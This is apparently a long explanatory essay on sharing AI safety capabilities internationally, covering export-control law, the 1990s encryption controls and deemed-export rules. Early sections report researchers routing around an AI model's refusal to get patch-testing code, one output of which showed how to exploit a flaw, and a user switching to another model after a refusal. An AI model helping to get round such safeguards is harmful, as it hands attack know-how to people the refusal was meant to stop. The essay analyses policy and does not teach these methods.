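# Can defensive AI safety capabilities be shared internationally without spreading offensive ones?

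## The question and the terms it needs

Defensive AI safety capabilities are tools and methods for finding out what an AI system can do, keeping it from doing harm, and repairing software that others might attack with it. Governments, companies and universities in many countries have reason to share them because the harms cross borders easily. But many are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military ends, or both defence and attack.

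A list of a program's flaws and their repairs helps the owner fix the program, but it also shows an attacker where to break in. In June 2026 Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom the AI company Anthropic had asked for an opinion, described a real example in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Researchers had given several Anthropic models open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs in which the researchers had planted flaws. One model, Claude Fable 5, refused to review the code for security issues but repaired it when asked. Over several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts for testing the patches. A script that tests a patch has to try to trigger the flaw, and it may well succeed on an unpatched machine. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model produced code that showed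 how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris considered the work routine defense, but the US government saw enough danger in the same output to bar every foreign national from the model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Froman wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

Publishing a finished repair can reveal a flaw just as well. The maintainers of a web library for the programming language OCaml posted a repair for public discussion on 14 August 2026 and released the fixed version on 20 August, according to the timeline in OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). Willison (2026) relayed that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, saw probes for that kind of flaw arrive at his website about ten minutes after the repair was posted. He was used to having a few days. He then showed with his own AI agents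 that a slight hint is enough to find a bug, switching to a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, when Claude Fable refused the task. The same tools were also helping defenders. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, and roughly three-quarters of them contained something that needed a look.

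The question is whether anyone can separate the defensive part of such capabilities from the offensive part, so that only the defensive part crosses borders freely. The answer depends a good deal on exactly what is shared.

### Four things to share

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. It has three parts: the software that runs the test, such as Inspect, which the UK's AI Safety Institute built; the test data, meaning the questions or tasks and the means of scoring them; and elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. A recipient may get all three, as code, data and a written method, or only some of them. Some parts are more sensitive than others, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which sorts areas of safety research by the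 risk of sharing them. General test software reveals little. An elicitation technique may improve a rival's model directly, because a technique that improves performance in a test also improves it in use. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which developers have since built into some reasoning models. Test data for a dangerous skill poses a less obvious risk, because it gives a developer who wants that skill a score to aim at.

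A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Sharing one could mean handing over its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and allow whoever holds them to run and alter it. It could also mean handing over the examples used to train it, which include descriptions of the things it should block. Or the company could keep the classifier and run it in front of its own model, where it would block some requests from customers abroad. Handing over a copy carries an added risk because the holder can privately test attacks on it until one gets through.

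Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system or its safeguards to find weaknesses before others do. It produces mostly written material, such as a method, a collection of prompts, and perhaps a few scripts. With AI models, the typical finding is a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of requests. A developer can use a jailbreak report to fix the weakness, but until the fix is in place, anyone else can use the same report to exploit it. Of all the things people might share, red-teaming results are the ones whose harmless part is hardest to identify.

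Model access can mean receiving a model's weights or using the model remotely. A recipient who gets the weights has the whole model, and nobody can take it back. A recipient with remote access sends requests to a server that somebody else controls, and the operator can log a request, refuse it or close the account. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that lets chosen organisations use a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, participants reach the model through Anthropic's own interface or one of three cloud services. Remote operation also makes tiered access possible, which means offering one model with different safeguards to different groups of users, according to how far they are trusted. For example, Anthropic released the model underlying Fable 5 to a small number of trusted partners under a second name, Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

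### How export control works

Export control law governs most such transfers, and it was written with physical goods in mind. American export controls matter most here because so many of the models and tools come from American companies.

An exporter begins by classifying the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, maintains a control list on which each entry has a code such as 4A001. The first digit gives the category, from 0 for nuclear materials to 9 for aerospace, with computers at 4. The letter gives the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology. Items that fall under the rules but match no entry go into a catch-all class called EAR99. The exporter checks the code against a chart of countries to see whether the transfer needs a licence, which is a government's permission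 for a particular export. If the transfer meets the published terms of an exception, which is a standing permission, the exporter can skip the application. According to BIS, "a relatively small percentage" of the exports under its rules require an application.

The questions for exporters in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) include what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. These questions lead to three kinds of export control. Control by item depends on what the item is, as judged by features such as its key length or its entry on a control list. Control by purpose, or end-use control, depends on what the item will be used for. Control by recipient, or end-user control, depends on who will receive it. Real rules combine these controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), an item that normally needs no licence for a given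 country can still need one because of the recipient.

A program that scans software for flaws could be controlled by item, purpose or recipient. Control by item requires the exporter to get a licence if the scanner's technical features match a list entry, whoever the buyer is. Control by purpose allows a hospital to obtain the scanner to examine its own network, but allows nobody to obtain it to find a way into someone else's. Control by recipient allows transfers only to approved names. Each rule has a different weakness. An official can inspect technical features before the transfer, but a defender's tool and an attacker's may have the same features. Purpose is closer to what the government cares about, but on the day of the transfer there is only the recipient's promise to go on. The exporter can check the recipient's identity before the transfer, but can't check who gets the scanner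 if the recipient passes it on.

Other countries work from similar lists, largely because they agreed on them together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a voluntary agreement among 42 states on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. Each state applies the lists through its own law. In the European Union, the dual-use regulation makes the Wassenaar standards directly binding on all member states (SIPRI, 2026).

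Almost nothing described in the previous section is shipped physically. An intangible transfer is the passing of controlled software or know-how without a physical shipment, for example by email, download, teaching or remote access. The Council of the EU's *Export Controls on Transfers of Software and Technology by Intangible Means* (2005) gives the examples of an engineer who sends sensitive data by fax or over a company intranet and a researcher who makes know-how available abroad through scientific exchange. Such transfers do not pass through customs. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) recommends that states control them whether they are oral or electronic, and it counts training, working knowledge and consulting as technology, as well as documents. In place of a border check, it recommends that exporters record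 what technology they transferred under licence, when, and to which end user, and that the authorities be able to inspect these records.

American law does not distinguish between tangible and intangible transfers, according to CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, which cites the State Department. But enforcement differs. Officers can open a shipment of microelectronics, and controls on physical goods have historically fared far better than controls on software and data, as Sherman wrote in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026).

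US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. For someone with ties to several foreign countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines the country as a general policy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. A similar rule applies abroad. If a firm in country A shows controlled American technology to an employee from country B, it may need a licence as though it were sending the technology to B. The definition in *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* covers source code, the form that programmers read and write, but not object code, the form that machines run. The rule therefore concerns what a person can learn, and it fits awkwardly with a product whose value lies in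 what it does.

Export controls deliberately leave out a large amount of research and public information. Under the Wassenaar text, controls should not apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research. The American rules likewise exempt fundamental research, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* describes as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. According to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, this exemption is why most university research is not subject to the deemed-export rule. As a result, a laboratory may fall under the controls if it sends a safety test privately to one trusted colleague abroad, but may be exempt if it posts the same test publicly.

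### What a working line would need

A successful partition has to meet three conditions.

- **Separation.** The defensive part works without the offensive part.
- **Conversion.** A recipient cannot cheaply turn the defensive part into the offensive one.
- **Checking.** The people who enforce the line can tell which side of it a given thing falls on.

These tests apply to every attempt to draw such a line, from the encryption rules of the 1990s to the AI models of 2026.

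In the early 1960s the United States shared a safety technology with the Soviet Union without spreading an offensive one. It provided basic designs for Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The locks were separable from the bomb, and nobody could use a description of one to build a warhead. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the exchange partly to a common interest in avoiding accidents and partly to the simplicity of the early locks, which American officials could explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

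Software flaws are very different. Anthropic attributes the security skill of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in Project Glasswing, directly to its general coding skill, because a model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find the weak points. This makes separation difficult. Conversion is also a problem, as the OCaml repair shows, because outsiders started testing for the flaw it closed within ten minutes. Whether conversion counts as happening "cheaply" depends on what the attacker would spend to get the same result another way. If a freely available model would do the job, a line around the restricted one protects very little, even if it meets all three conditions. Checking can also fail on its own, because test software and elicitation notes may be distinct but still be sent out in the same email.

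### Share widely, restrict, or choose the recipients

Moussouris, who favours sharing widely, argues in the Luta Security piece that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, so nobody can remove the dangerous ability from a model without making it worse at defence. She accepts that attackers can use the same technique but, as Kahn (2026) reported, thinks its value to defenders outweighs that risk. The OCaml episode is some evidence against her view, since the attackers there needed minutes and the defenders took six days to ship a release.

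Others would restrict sharing because, they argue, attackers and defenders can use the same knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues describe people who are suspicious of cooperation on AI and see it as an unacceptable risk to national security. The argument for restriction is strongest for things that can't be taken back once shared, such as published weights or a written method. It is weaker for remote access, which the operator can cut off. Advocates of restriction also have to account for the defenders who would go without these capabilities.

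Anthropic's approach has been to choose who gets access. In April 2026 it announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and gave it to roughly 50 partners. It later added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced tools. Choosing recipients avoids the need to separate defensive capabilities from offensive ones, since a trusted partner can have both, but it depends entirely on how reliably partners can be vetted and how many can be.

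Much of the disagreement is about time. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, withholding a model gives defenders months at most, and how much that helps depends on how fast they can fix flaws. By June 2026 the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the bottleneck had already moved from finding flaws to verifying and patching them.

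## Encryption exports, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s the most advanced methods in the United States were classified, and were used mainly by soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely set policy on them, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed encryption too, but American law still listed most of it as a munition, so exporting it required the State Department's permission.

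The words "defensive" and "offensive" fit encryption awkwardly. Encryption only protects its user, and the US government worried that the user might be an enemy. In a declaration that appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a senior State Department official argued that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep vital information from the United States. The official had terrorists and drug smugglers in mind as well as armies.

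According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study by a committee of outside experts, senior intelligence officials accepted that their agencies would lose some of their ability to read foreign communications in the long run. They wanted the controls to slow that loss. The controls also let officials learn what was coming onto the market and influence it, because a company that wanted a licence had to explain its product to the government in detail.

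The United States controlled encryption exports mainly by item, according to what the software did and how strong its encryption was. From 1990, software that only checked who a user was, or whether a file had changed, came under the Commerce Department's milder rules for dual-use goods, while software that concealed the content of a message generally stayed on the munitions list. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, mass-market programs that concealed messages could also move to the Commerce rules if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Some exceptions depended on purpose or recipient. Products built only for banking could have encryption of any strength, and American-controlled firms abroad could usually get a licence for something stronger than 40 bits.

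### Snuffle and the line by function

Drawing the line by function was reasonable, because a program that checks a password hides nothing from an intelligence agency, and almost everyone gains if passwords are harder to fake. Such checks often use a hash function, which turns an input into a fixed-size, usually smaller output. If someone alters the input, the output no longer matches. With a one-way hash function, nobody can work back from the output to the input. The munitions rules did not cover these functions.

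In 1990 Daniel Bernstein, then a student and later a professor of mathematics and computer science, wrote a program called Snuffle to prove that anyone could easily turn a good hash function into a cipher, meaning a method of encryption. The exception for hash functions "struck me as silly", he recalled in a later design paper, which graydon quotes in *chacha*.

The construction is easiest to follow in a cleaner version that Bernstein designed 15 years later and explained in *The Salsa20 family of stream ciphers* (2007). Two people share a secret key and do the following.

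1. The sender feeds the key, a number unique to the message and a block number into the hash function. The output is a block of 64 bytes that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The sender lines up the first 64 bytes of the message with this block and compares them bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits match and 1 where they differ. The result is the encrypted text.
3. For the next 64 bytes, the sender raises the block number by one and hashes again.
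4. The receiver, who has the same key, computes the same blocks and compares them with the encrypted text in the same way. This restores the message.

In symbols, let P_i be block i of the message, k the key, n the message's unique number, H the hash function and ⊕ the bit-by-bit comparison. The encrypted block is C_i = P_i ⊕ H(k, n, i). Applying the same hash output twice cancels it out, so P_i = C_i ⊕ H(k, n, i). For example, computers usually store the letter "H" as 01001000. If the hash function produces the byte 10110101, the sender transmits 11111101. The receiver compares 11111101 with 10110101 and gets 01001000 back.

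The receiver can read the message even though nobody can reverse the hash function, because in this version the message never goes through that function. The hash function only makes the mask, and the receiver uses the key to make the same mask.

The original program, which Bernstein posted as *snuffle, a very simple Snefru-based encryption package* (1990), was a little more elaborate. It used Snefru, a hash function by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle that Xerox gave away. Every 32 characters, Snuffle combines the key with a record of its last 64 steps and hashes the result to produce 32 new bytes. To encrypt a character, it adds the character, two earlier values and one of the new bytes to a running total, then sends the total. The receiving program rebuilds the record from the encrypted text, uses the key to compute the same 32 bytes, and reverses the additions. An eavesdropper can also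 rebuild the record but can't compute the bytes without the key. The manual describes encryption and hashing as "fundamentally equivalent." Bernstein warned readers not to send the program abroad without asking the authorities.

In June 1992, Bernstein submitted his *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for snuffle 5.0 software* to the State Department. He wrote that the encryption and decryption code in his two programs was only 15 lines each and relied entirely on a hash function. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to publish the programs, a set of instructions in plain English, and even the academic paper describing the method. It dropped the licence requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

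The version he submitted did not include a hash function and could not encrypt anything without one. Hash functions, which did the scrambling, could be exported freely, while the government controlled a few pages on how to use one for encryption. Of the three conditions for a working line, this line met the separation condition, since hash functions are useful on their own. It failed the conversion condition because turning a hash function into encryption took only 15 lines of code. Officials could have closed the gap by controlling hash functions as well, but people abroad would then have lost a basic tool for checking passwords and files.

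Despite Snuffle, the line could still keep encryption from people who bought their software, though it could do very little about people who wrote their own. Most people who want encryption want a finished product, and a foreign office manager in 1992 was not going to compile a program in C.

In court, the government quoted the NSA's recommendation that encryption software be controlled "solely on the basis of what it does". But according to the National Research Council, the State Department and the NSA also claimed control over products without encryption if they had a socket, a place where users could plug in their own encryption. The written rules did not mention sockets. Once officials had noticed how easily users could add encryption to a product, they had a reason to control anything that someone might convert this way, which includes a great deal of ordinary software.

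Drawing the line by function also deprived defenders of tools that the government had never meant to restrict. Kerberos, a system that checks users' identities on a network, could also encrypt connections, though only a small amount of its code supported that. Both features relied on the same encryption module, so most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the cryptographic code, including the code for checking identities. The council knew of nobody who had obtained a formal ruling on whether a version that only checked identities could have been exported. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including the permitted ones, because it expected trouble over exports.

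### Forty bits, fifty-six bits and the Clipper chip

The limit on encryption strength was much easier to check. To confirm that a 40-bit product used an approved method correctly, the State Department sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data and sent it back, and officials compared the result with the correct answer. But the council could find no specific analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

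Key length matters because an attacker can always try every key in turn. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. That gives the following totals:

- 40 bits: 2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776 keys, or about 1.1 trillion.
- 56 bits: 2^56 = 72,057,594,037,927,936 keys, or about 72 quadrillion.

A 56-bit key gives an attacker 65,536 (2^16) times as much work as a 40-bit key, while the user hardly notices the difference. Users who could choose freely therefore had little reason to accept 40 bits.

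Outsiders soon broke 40-bit keys in public. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took up a challenge to decrypt an order form sent to the web company Netscape's online shop in "secure" mode. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after trying slightly more than half the possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same job in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tried more than 830,000 keys per second, so trying every 40-bit key would take about 15 days.

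Searching the full set of 56-bit keys at the same speed would have taken about 2,750 years. An attacker would have needed 65,536 such machines to finish in 15 days, and at the student's price they would have cost more than $5 billion. If attackers had relied only on computers doubling in speed every 18 months, they would have waited 24 years to make up for the 16 extra bits.

In 1997 volunteers who pooled thousands of ordinary computers over the internet found a 56-bit key within months. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine from chips designed for the task and found a 56-bit key in days. The $5 billion estimate is wrong because it assumes the attacker buys general-purpose computers one at a time.

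Limiting the key length of exported encryption could serve the government only if the permitted keys were weak enough for the NSA to break but strong enough to keep everyone else out. A length that met both conditions may have existed in 1992, but it was bound to rise as computers improved, and a product sold with 40-bit keys kept them for as long as people used it. By 1996, 40-bit keys no longer protected foreign customers from a student with access to one good computer.

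The Clinton administration looked for a way around this choice between strong encryption and readable messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while the government kept copies of the keys in escrow for legally authorized wiretaps. Export limits could then depend on who held the spare keys instead of how strong the encryption was. But the plan gave customers abroad no reason to prefer an American product, since the US government would hold keys to their calls. It also created a store of keys that someone might steal or misuse, and the chip never sold widely.

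The administration continued to promote key escrow for a few years after the Clipper chip. In August 1995 it offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were "properly escrowed". In late 1996 it eased controls on products with key recovery, a similar arrangement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. By 1998 it was retreating from the key recovery requirement and had relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in general. That year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine showed that 56-bit keys gave little protection.

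### Books, disks and the First Amendment

The rules also treated the same program differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 officials ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely. When Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked about a diskette containing the same programs, they told him it was a "defense article" and needed a licence.

Phil Zimmermann's program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) became the best-known test of this distinction. Released for free in 1991, it gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. According to his declaration in the Bernstein case, Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software online. The government dropped the investigation in early 1996 without charging him. PGP's supporters also printed its source code as a book, which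 could be exported legally, and people abroad scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program.

Officials knew that code could be exported this way. When they rewrote the rules in 1996, they kept the exemption for print but reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Banning such books would have meant censoring print, which American courts rarely allow. Without a ban, a determined exporter could get around the control on disks by paying for printing and scanning.

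Bernstein sued in February 1995, arguing that requiring a licence to publish Snuffle violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal district court in California agreed with him in 1996 and again in August 1997, after the government had changed its rules. The 1997 decision barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. The judge suspended that order two weeks later while the government appealed (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

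On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion depended on the difference between source code and object code, the form that machines run. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to express exact ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can direct a computer without informing anybody. Fletcher answered that expression does not lose its protection because it also has a practical use.

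The licensing procedure mattered as much to the court as the nature of code. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, but there was no time limit after a referral. Courts could not review refusals. Because scientists needed permission before they published, the court treated the system as a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that American judges distrust most.

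The judges emphasised that their holding was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, expressed no view on object code, and did not rule out every restriction on security grounds. A court can allow a prior restraint if publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation, but the government did not argue that Snuffle met that test. The case therefore gives little guidance on code whose publication might cause immediate harm.

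Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that professors sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but he thought most people who obtain encryption code want it for what it does, so exporting it was more like handing over a tool than giving a speech. He noted that the rules did not restrict printed articles, which suggested to him that the government wanted to control working tools rather than suppress ideas. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

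The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months after issuing it, on 30 September 1999, when its judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the regulations and the case went back to the district court.

A second case produced a ruling that lasted. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.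 The judges said that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but that the government must show that the harms are real and that the rule would reduce them. They found that the record did not settle the matter and sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the new regulations.

Neither case established a right to export encryption. Their lasting result was that a government has to justify controls on source code as it would restrictions on other speech, though neither court extended this to object code.

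### From munition to reviewed export

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. On paper this was a large change. For goods on the munitions list, the State Department had no deadline, could refuse on very general grounds and did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. The Commerce Department normally had to decide within 120 days, needed specific grounds to refuse and had to consider foreign availability.

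The government stopped classifying commercial encryption as a munition but kept much of its control over encryption software. The new rules excluded this software from the usual exceptions for published software, the results of fundamental research, and software already available from foreign sources. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the author took steps to prevent foreigners from accessing it. Sharing it with foreigners inside the United States also counted, as a "deemed export."

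The larger change came in September 1999, when the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review, except in countries the United States considered terrorist states. Regulations issued in January 2000 ended the policy of limiting most foreign customers to weak keys. Export controls now relied on a review of the product and on who would receive it.

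Many of the export controls remained. Encryption items still needed a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception applied. The rules still covered most encryption software in electronic form, but not printed material. Researchers no longer had to wait for a licence to publish source code, but the government expected them to send it a notice or a copy.

Bernstein thought this was still unconstitutional and continued his case. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer said that officials did not want to hear about every small change that collaborating researchers made to their methods. The judge relied on assurances like this to dismiss the case in 2003, without deciding whether the rules then in force were constitutional (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). The researchers' freedom to collaborate therefore depended partly on a promise not to enforce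 the rules.

### What the delay was worth

Pyetranker (2015), in *An Umbrella in a Hurricane*, calls the American effort to restrict encryption exports in the late 1990s the most relevant recent failure in controlling technology across borders. The effort plainly failed if its aim was to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands for good. But intelligence officials had aimed to delay its spread, and the government has a better case that the controls did that.

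The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption enough to matter. American companies accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, and their products had a better reputation than any foreign rival's. When the rules kept encryption out of those products, few foreign companies offered alternatives that were as convenient. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. Much of the traffic that American agencies intercepted was still unencrypted.

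Critics of the export controls cited a count by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, which had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996 and judged the foreign ones comparable in quality to American ones. The controls still had an effect, mostly on people who did not go looking for encryption. A determined buyer could get a separate encryption program almost anywhere, but someone who bought an ordinary word processor or email program was unlikely to find strong encryption already in it.

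That is a serious weakness in a policy aimed at hostile governments and terrorists. The council noted that major powers tended to use encryption of their own making and that some foreign targets already had codes that could not be broken in practice. Controls on American products could do nothing against them. The controls could still help against careless targets, from whom an agency can learn a lot. It is hard to tell how much the controls did to keep traffic readable, because few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal and available. The council thought that the export rules and indifference to security probably both played a part. Nobody has a good estimate of how many extra months or years the rules kept traffic readable.

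The export rules also harmed some American companies. One multinational had customer-support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the computer files would have limited the damage. The rules had an informal exemption for American-controlled firms, but the site did not qualify because a Chinese company owned it. This hampered the multinational's efforts to install encryption there.

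### The weak keys that stayed behind

The most lasting cost came from a technical condition attached to the 40-bit exemption. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on a key for the session. If an outsider can break that agreement, the strength of the cipher that follows makes no difference. The exemption therefore capped this step as well. For the most common methods it allowed numbers of at most 512 bits. (These lengths are not comparable with the 40 and 56 bits of a cipher key, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts and does not have to try every value.)

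Developers who wanted to sell abroad built these export-grade options into their software, and servers supported them so that export versions of browsers could connect. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the options, but many servers kept supporting them because removing old code doesn't attract customers and may cut off a few existing ones.

In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let attackers exploit the leftover support for export-grade encryption. An attacker who could interfere with a connection altered its opening messages so that the server used export-grade keys, even though the browser had asked for strong ones. The browser didn't notice because of flaws in its software or in the protocol's design. The attacker could then break the 512-bit key exchange, which had become affordable, and read or change the traffic. FREAK worked against RSA and Logjam against Diffie-Hellman,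 two widely used methods of agreeing on a key. The victims could be Americans using American websites, whose encryption the export rules had never restricted.

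## Controls on knowledge and on foreign nationals, 1985 to 2020

The encryption rules mostly covered programs, which people had to copy to share. American export law also covers knowledge that people gain by reading a manual, examining a machine or talking to a colleague.

The US government decided which research to leave unrestricted before it wrote detailed controls on knowledge. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting research from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences study concluded in 1982 that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. President Reagan responded with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189. Under this directive, the products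 of fundamental research, the kind that scientists ordinarily publish, were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wanted to keep the results of such research secret had to classify them, and it had to consider doing so before it awarded the grant.

The directive made the government responsible for identifying secret projects in advance and let everyone else carry on. Academics were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole. The directive's last sentence rules out restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and the export control laws are statutes.

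### What the deemed-export rule covers

The deemed-export rule, which covers releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, is based on the Export Administration Act of 1979. The part of the Code of Federal Regulations that now contains the rule dates from March 1996. The rule combines control by item with control by recipient, because a release needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's country would need one.

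The meaning of "release" has narrowed. The older definition included foreign nationals' visual inspection of American equipment and facilities. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), an inspection counts only if it reveals technology or source code. A visitor who walks past a machine has usually received neither, and the same is true of an employee who could open a file but never does. A hacker who breaks into a database is responsible for the release, not an unwitting victim.

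"Technology" means information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. The regulations define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS reads the "and" literally, so information is "use" technology only if it covers all six activities. This reading has kept much university research outside the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* apply the test of the latest citizenship or permanent residency to an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. He counts as British, even on a visit to Germany or the United States, and still does if he later becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian citizenship. Holders of an American green card and people with refugee or asylum status are exempt from the deemed export rule. The State Department's arms regulations are stricter. According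 to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

Published information is exempt from BIS's rules, except for some encryption software. During the 2016 revision, one commenter called this a loophole because someone could free controlled technology from the rules by posting it on an obscure website, but BIS confirmed the exemption. Information taught in a university's catalogue courses is also exempt, regardless of who attends.

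The results of fundamental research are exempt from export controls if the researchers are free to publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* allows a sponsor to check a draft for its own confidential information, or to delay publication briefly for a patent. If the researchers accept other restrictions on publication, the results lose the exemption until those restrictions end. The exemption covers only what comes out of the research, so controlled technology supplied to the researchers stays controlled.

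### A university laboratory with a foreign student

Suppose an engineering laboratory has a five-axis machine tool, which can cut parts for cars and missiles. An Indian doctoral student on a student visa will use it to study how cutting tools wear out. The manufacturer has lent the laboratory the source code of the machine's controller on condition that nobody publishes it, and sending that code to India would require a licence.

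1. The student measures the wear on the tools. She and her professor are free to publish the measurements, so these are exempt.
2. A technician teaches her to operate and maintain the machine. She does not learn to install, repair, overhaul or refurbish it, so the lessons do not amount to "use" technology as BIS reads the term.
3. The source code sits in a shared folder. As long as she doesn't look at it, nobody has released it to her. If she opens the file and reads it, the university has exported the code to India, and it needed a licence first.
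4. She becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. If sending the code to the United Kingdom requires no licence, she may now read it. With an American green card, she could read it whatever the rule for any foreign country.

To get the licence, the university would have to submit her passport, her visa, a description of the technology, a plan for protecting it, and a résumé with no gap longer than 30 days. The Departments of Defense and State would review the application while the FBI and CIA checked her name. In 2007 this took about 40 days on average, not counting time spent waiting for missing information. The licence, if approved, would probably limit what she could see.

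The university can work through these steps only if it knows what it owns and who uses it. For its report *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General visited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency in the same department. The inspectors found a controlled five-axis machine tool in a laboratory that had about 45 foreign guest researchers at any time. It was unclear which of them had access to the machine or its manual. The institute did not know what other controlled equipment it had.

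### A thousand applications and one trial

*The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) gives the fullest figures. It is by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a group of executives, university leaders and former officials that the Secretary of Commerce had set up to review the rule. BIS returned some applications without a decision, often because they were incomplete or no licence was needed.

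| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 16% |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 7% |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 13% |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 10% |
| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 13% |
| 2007 | 1,056 | 85% | 14% |

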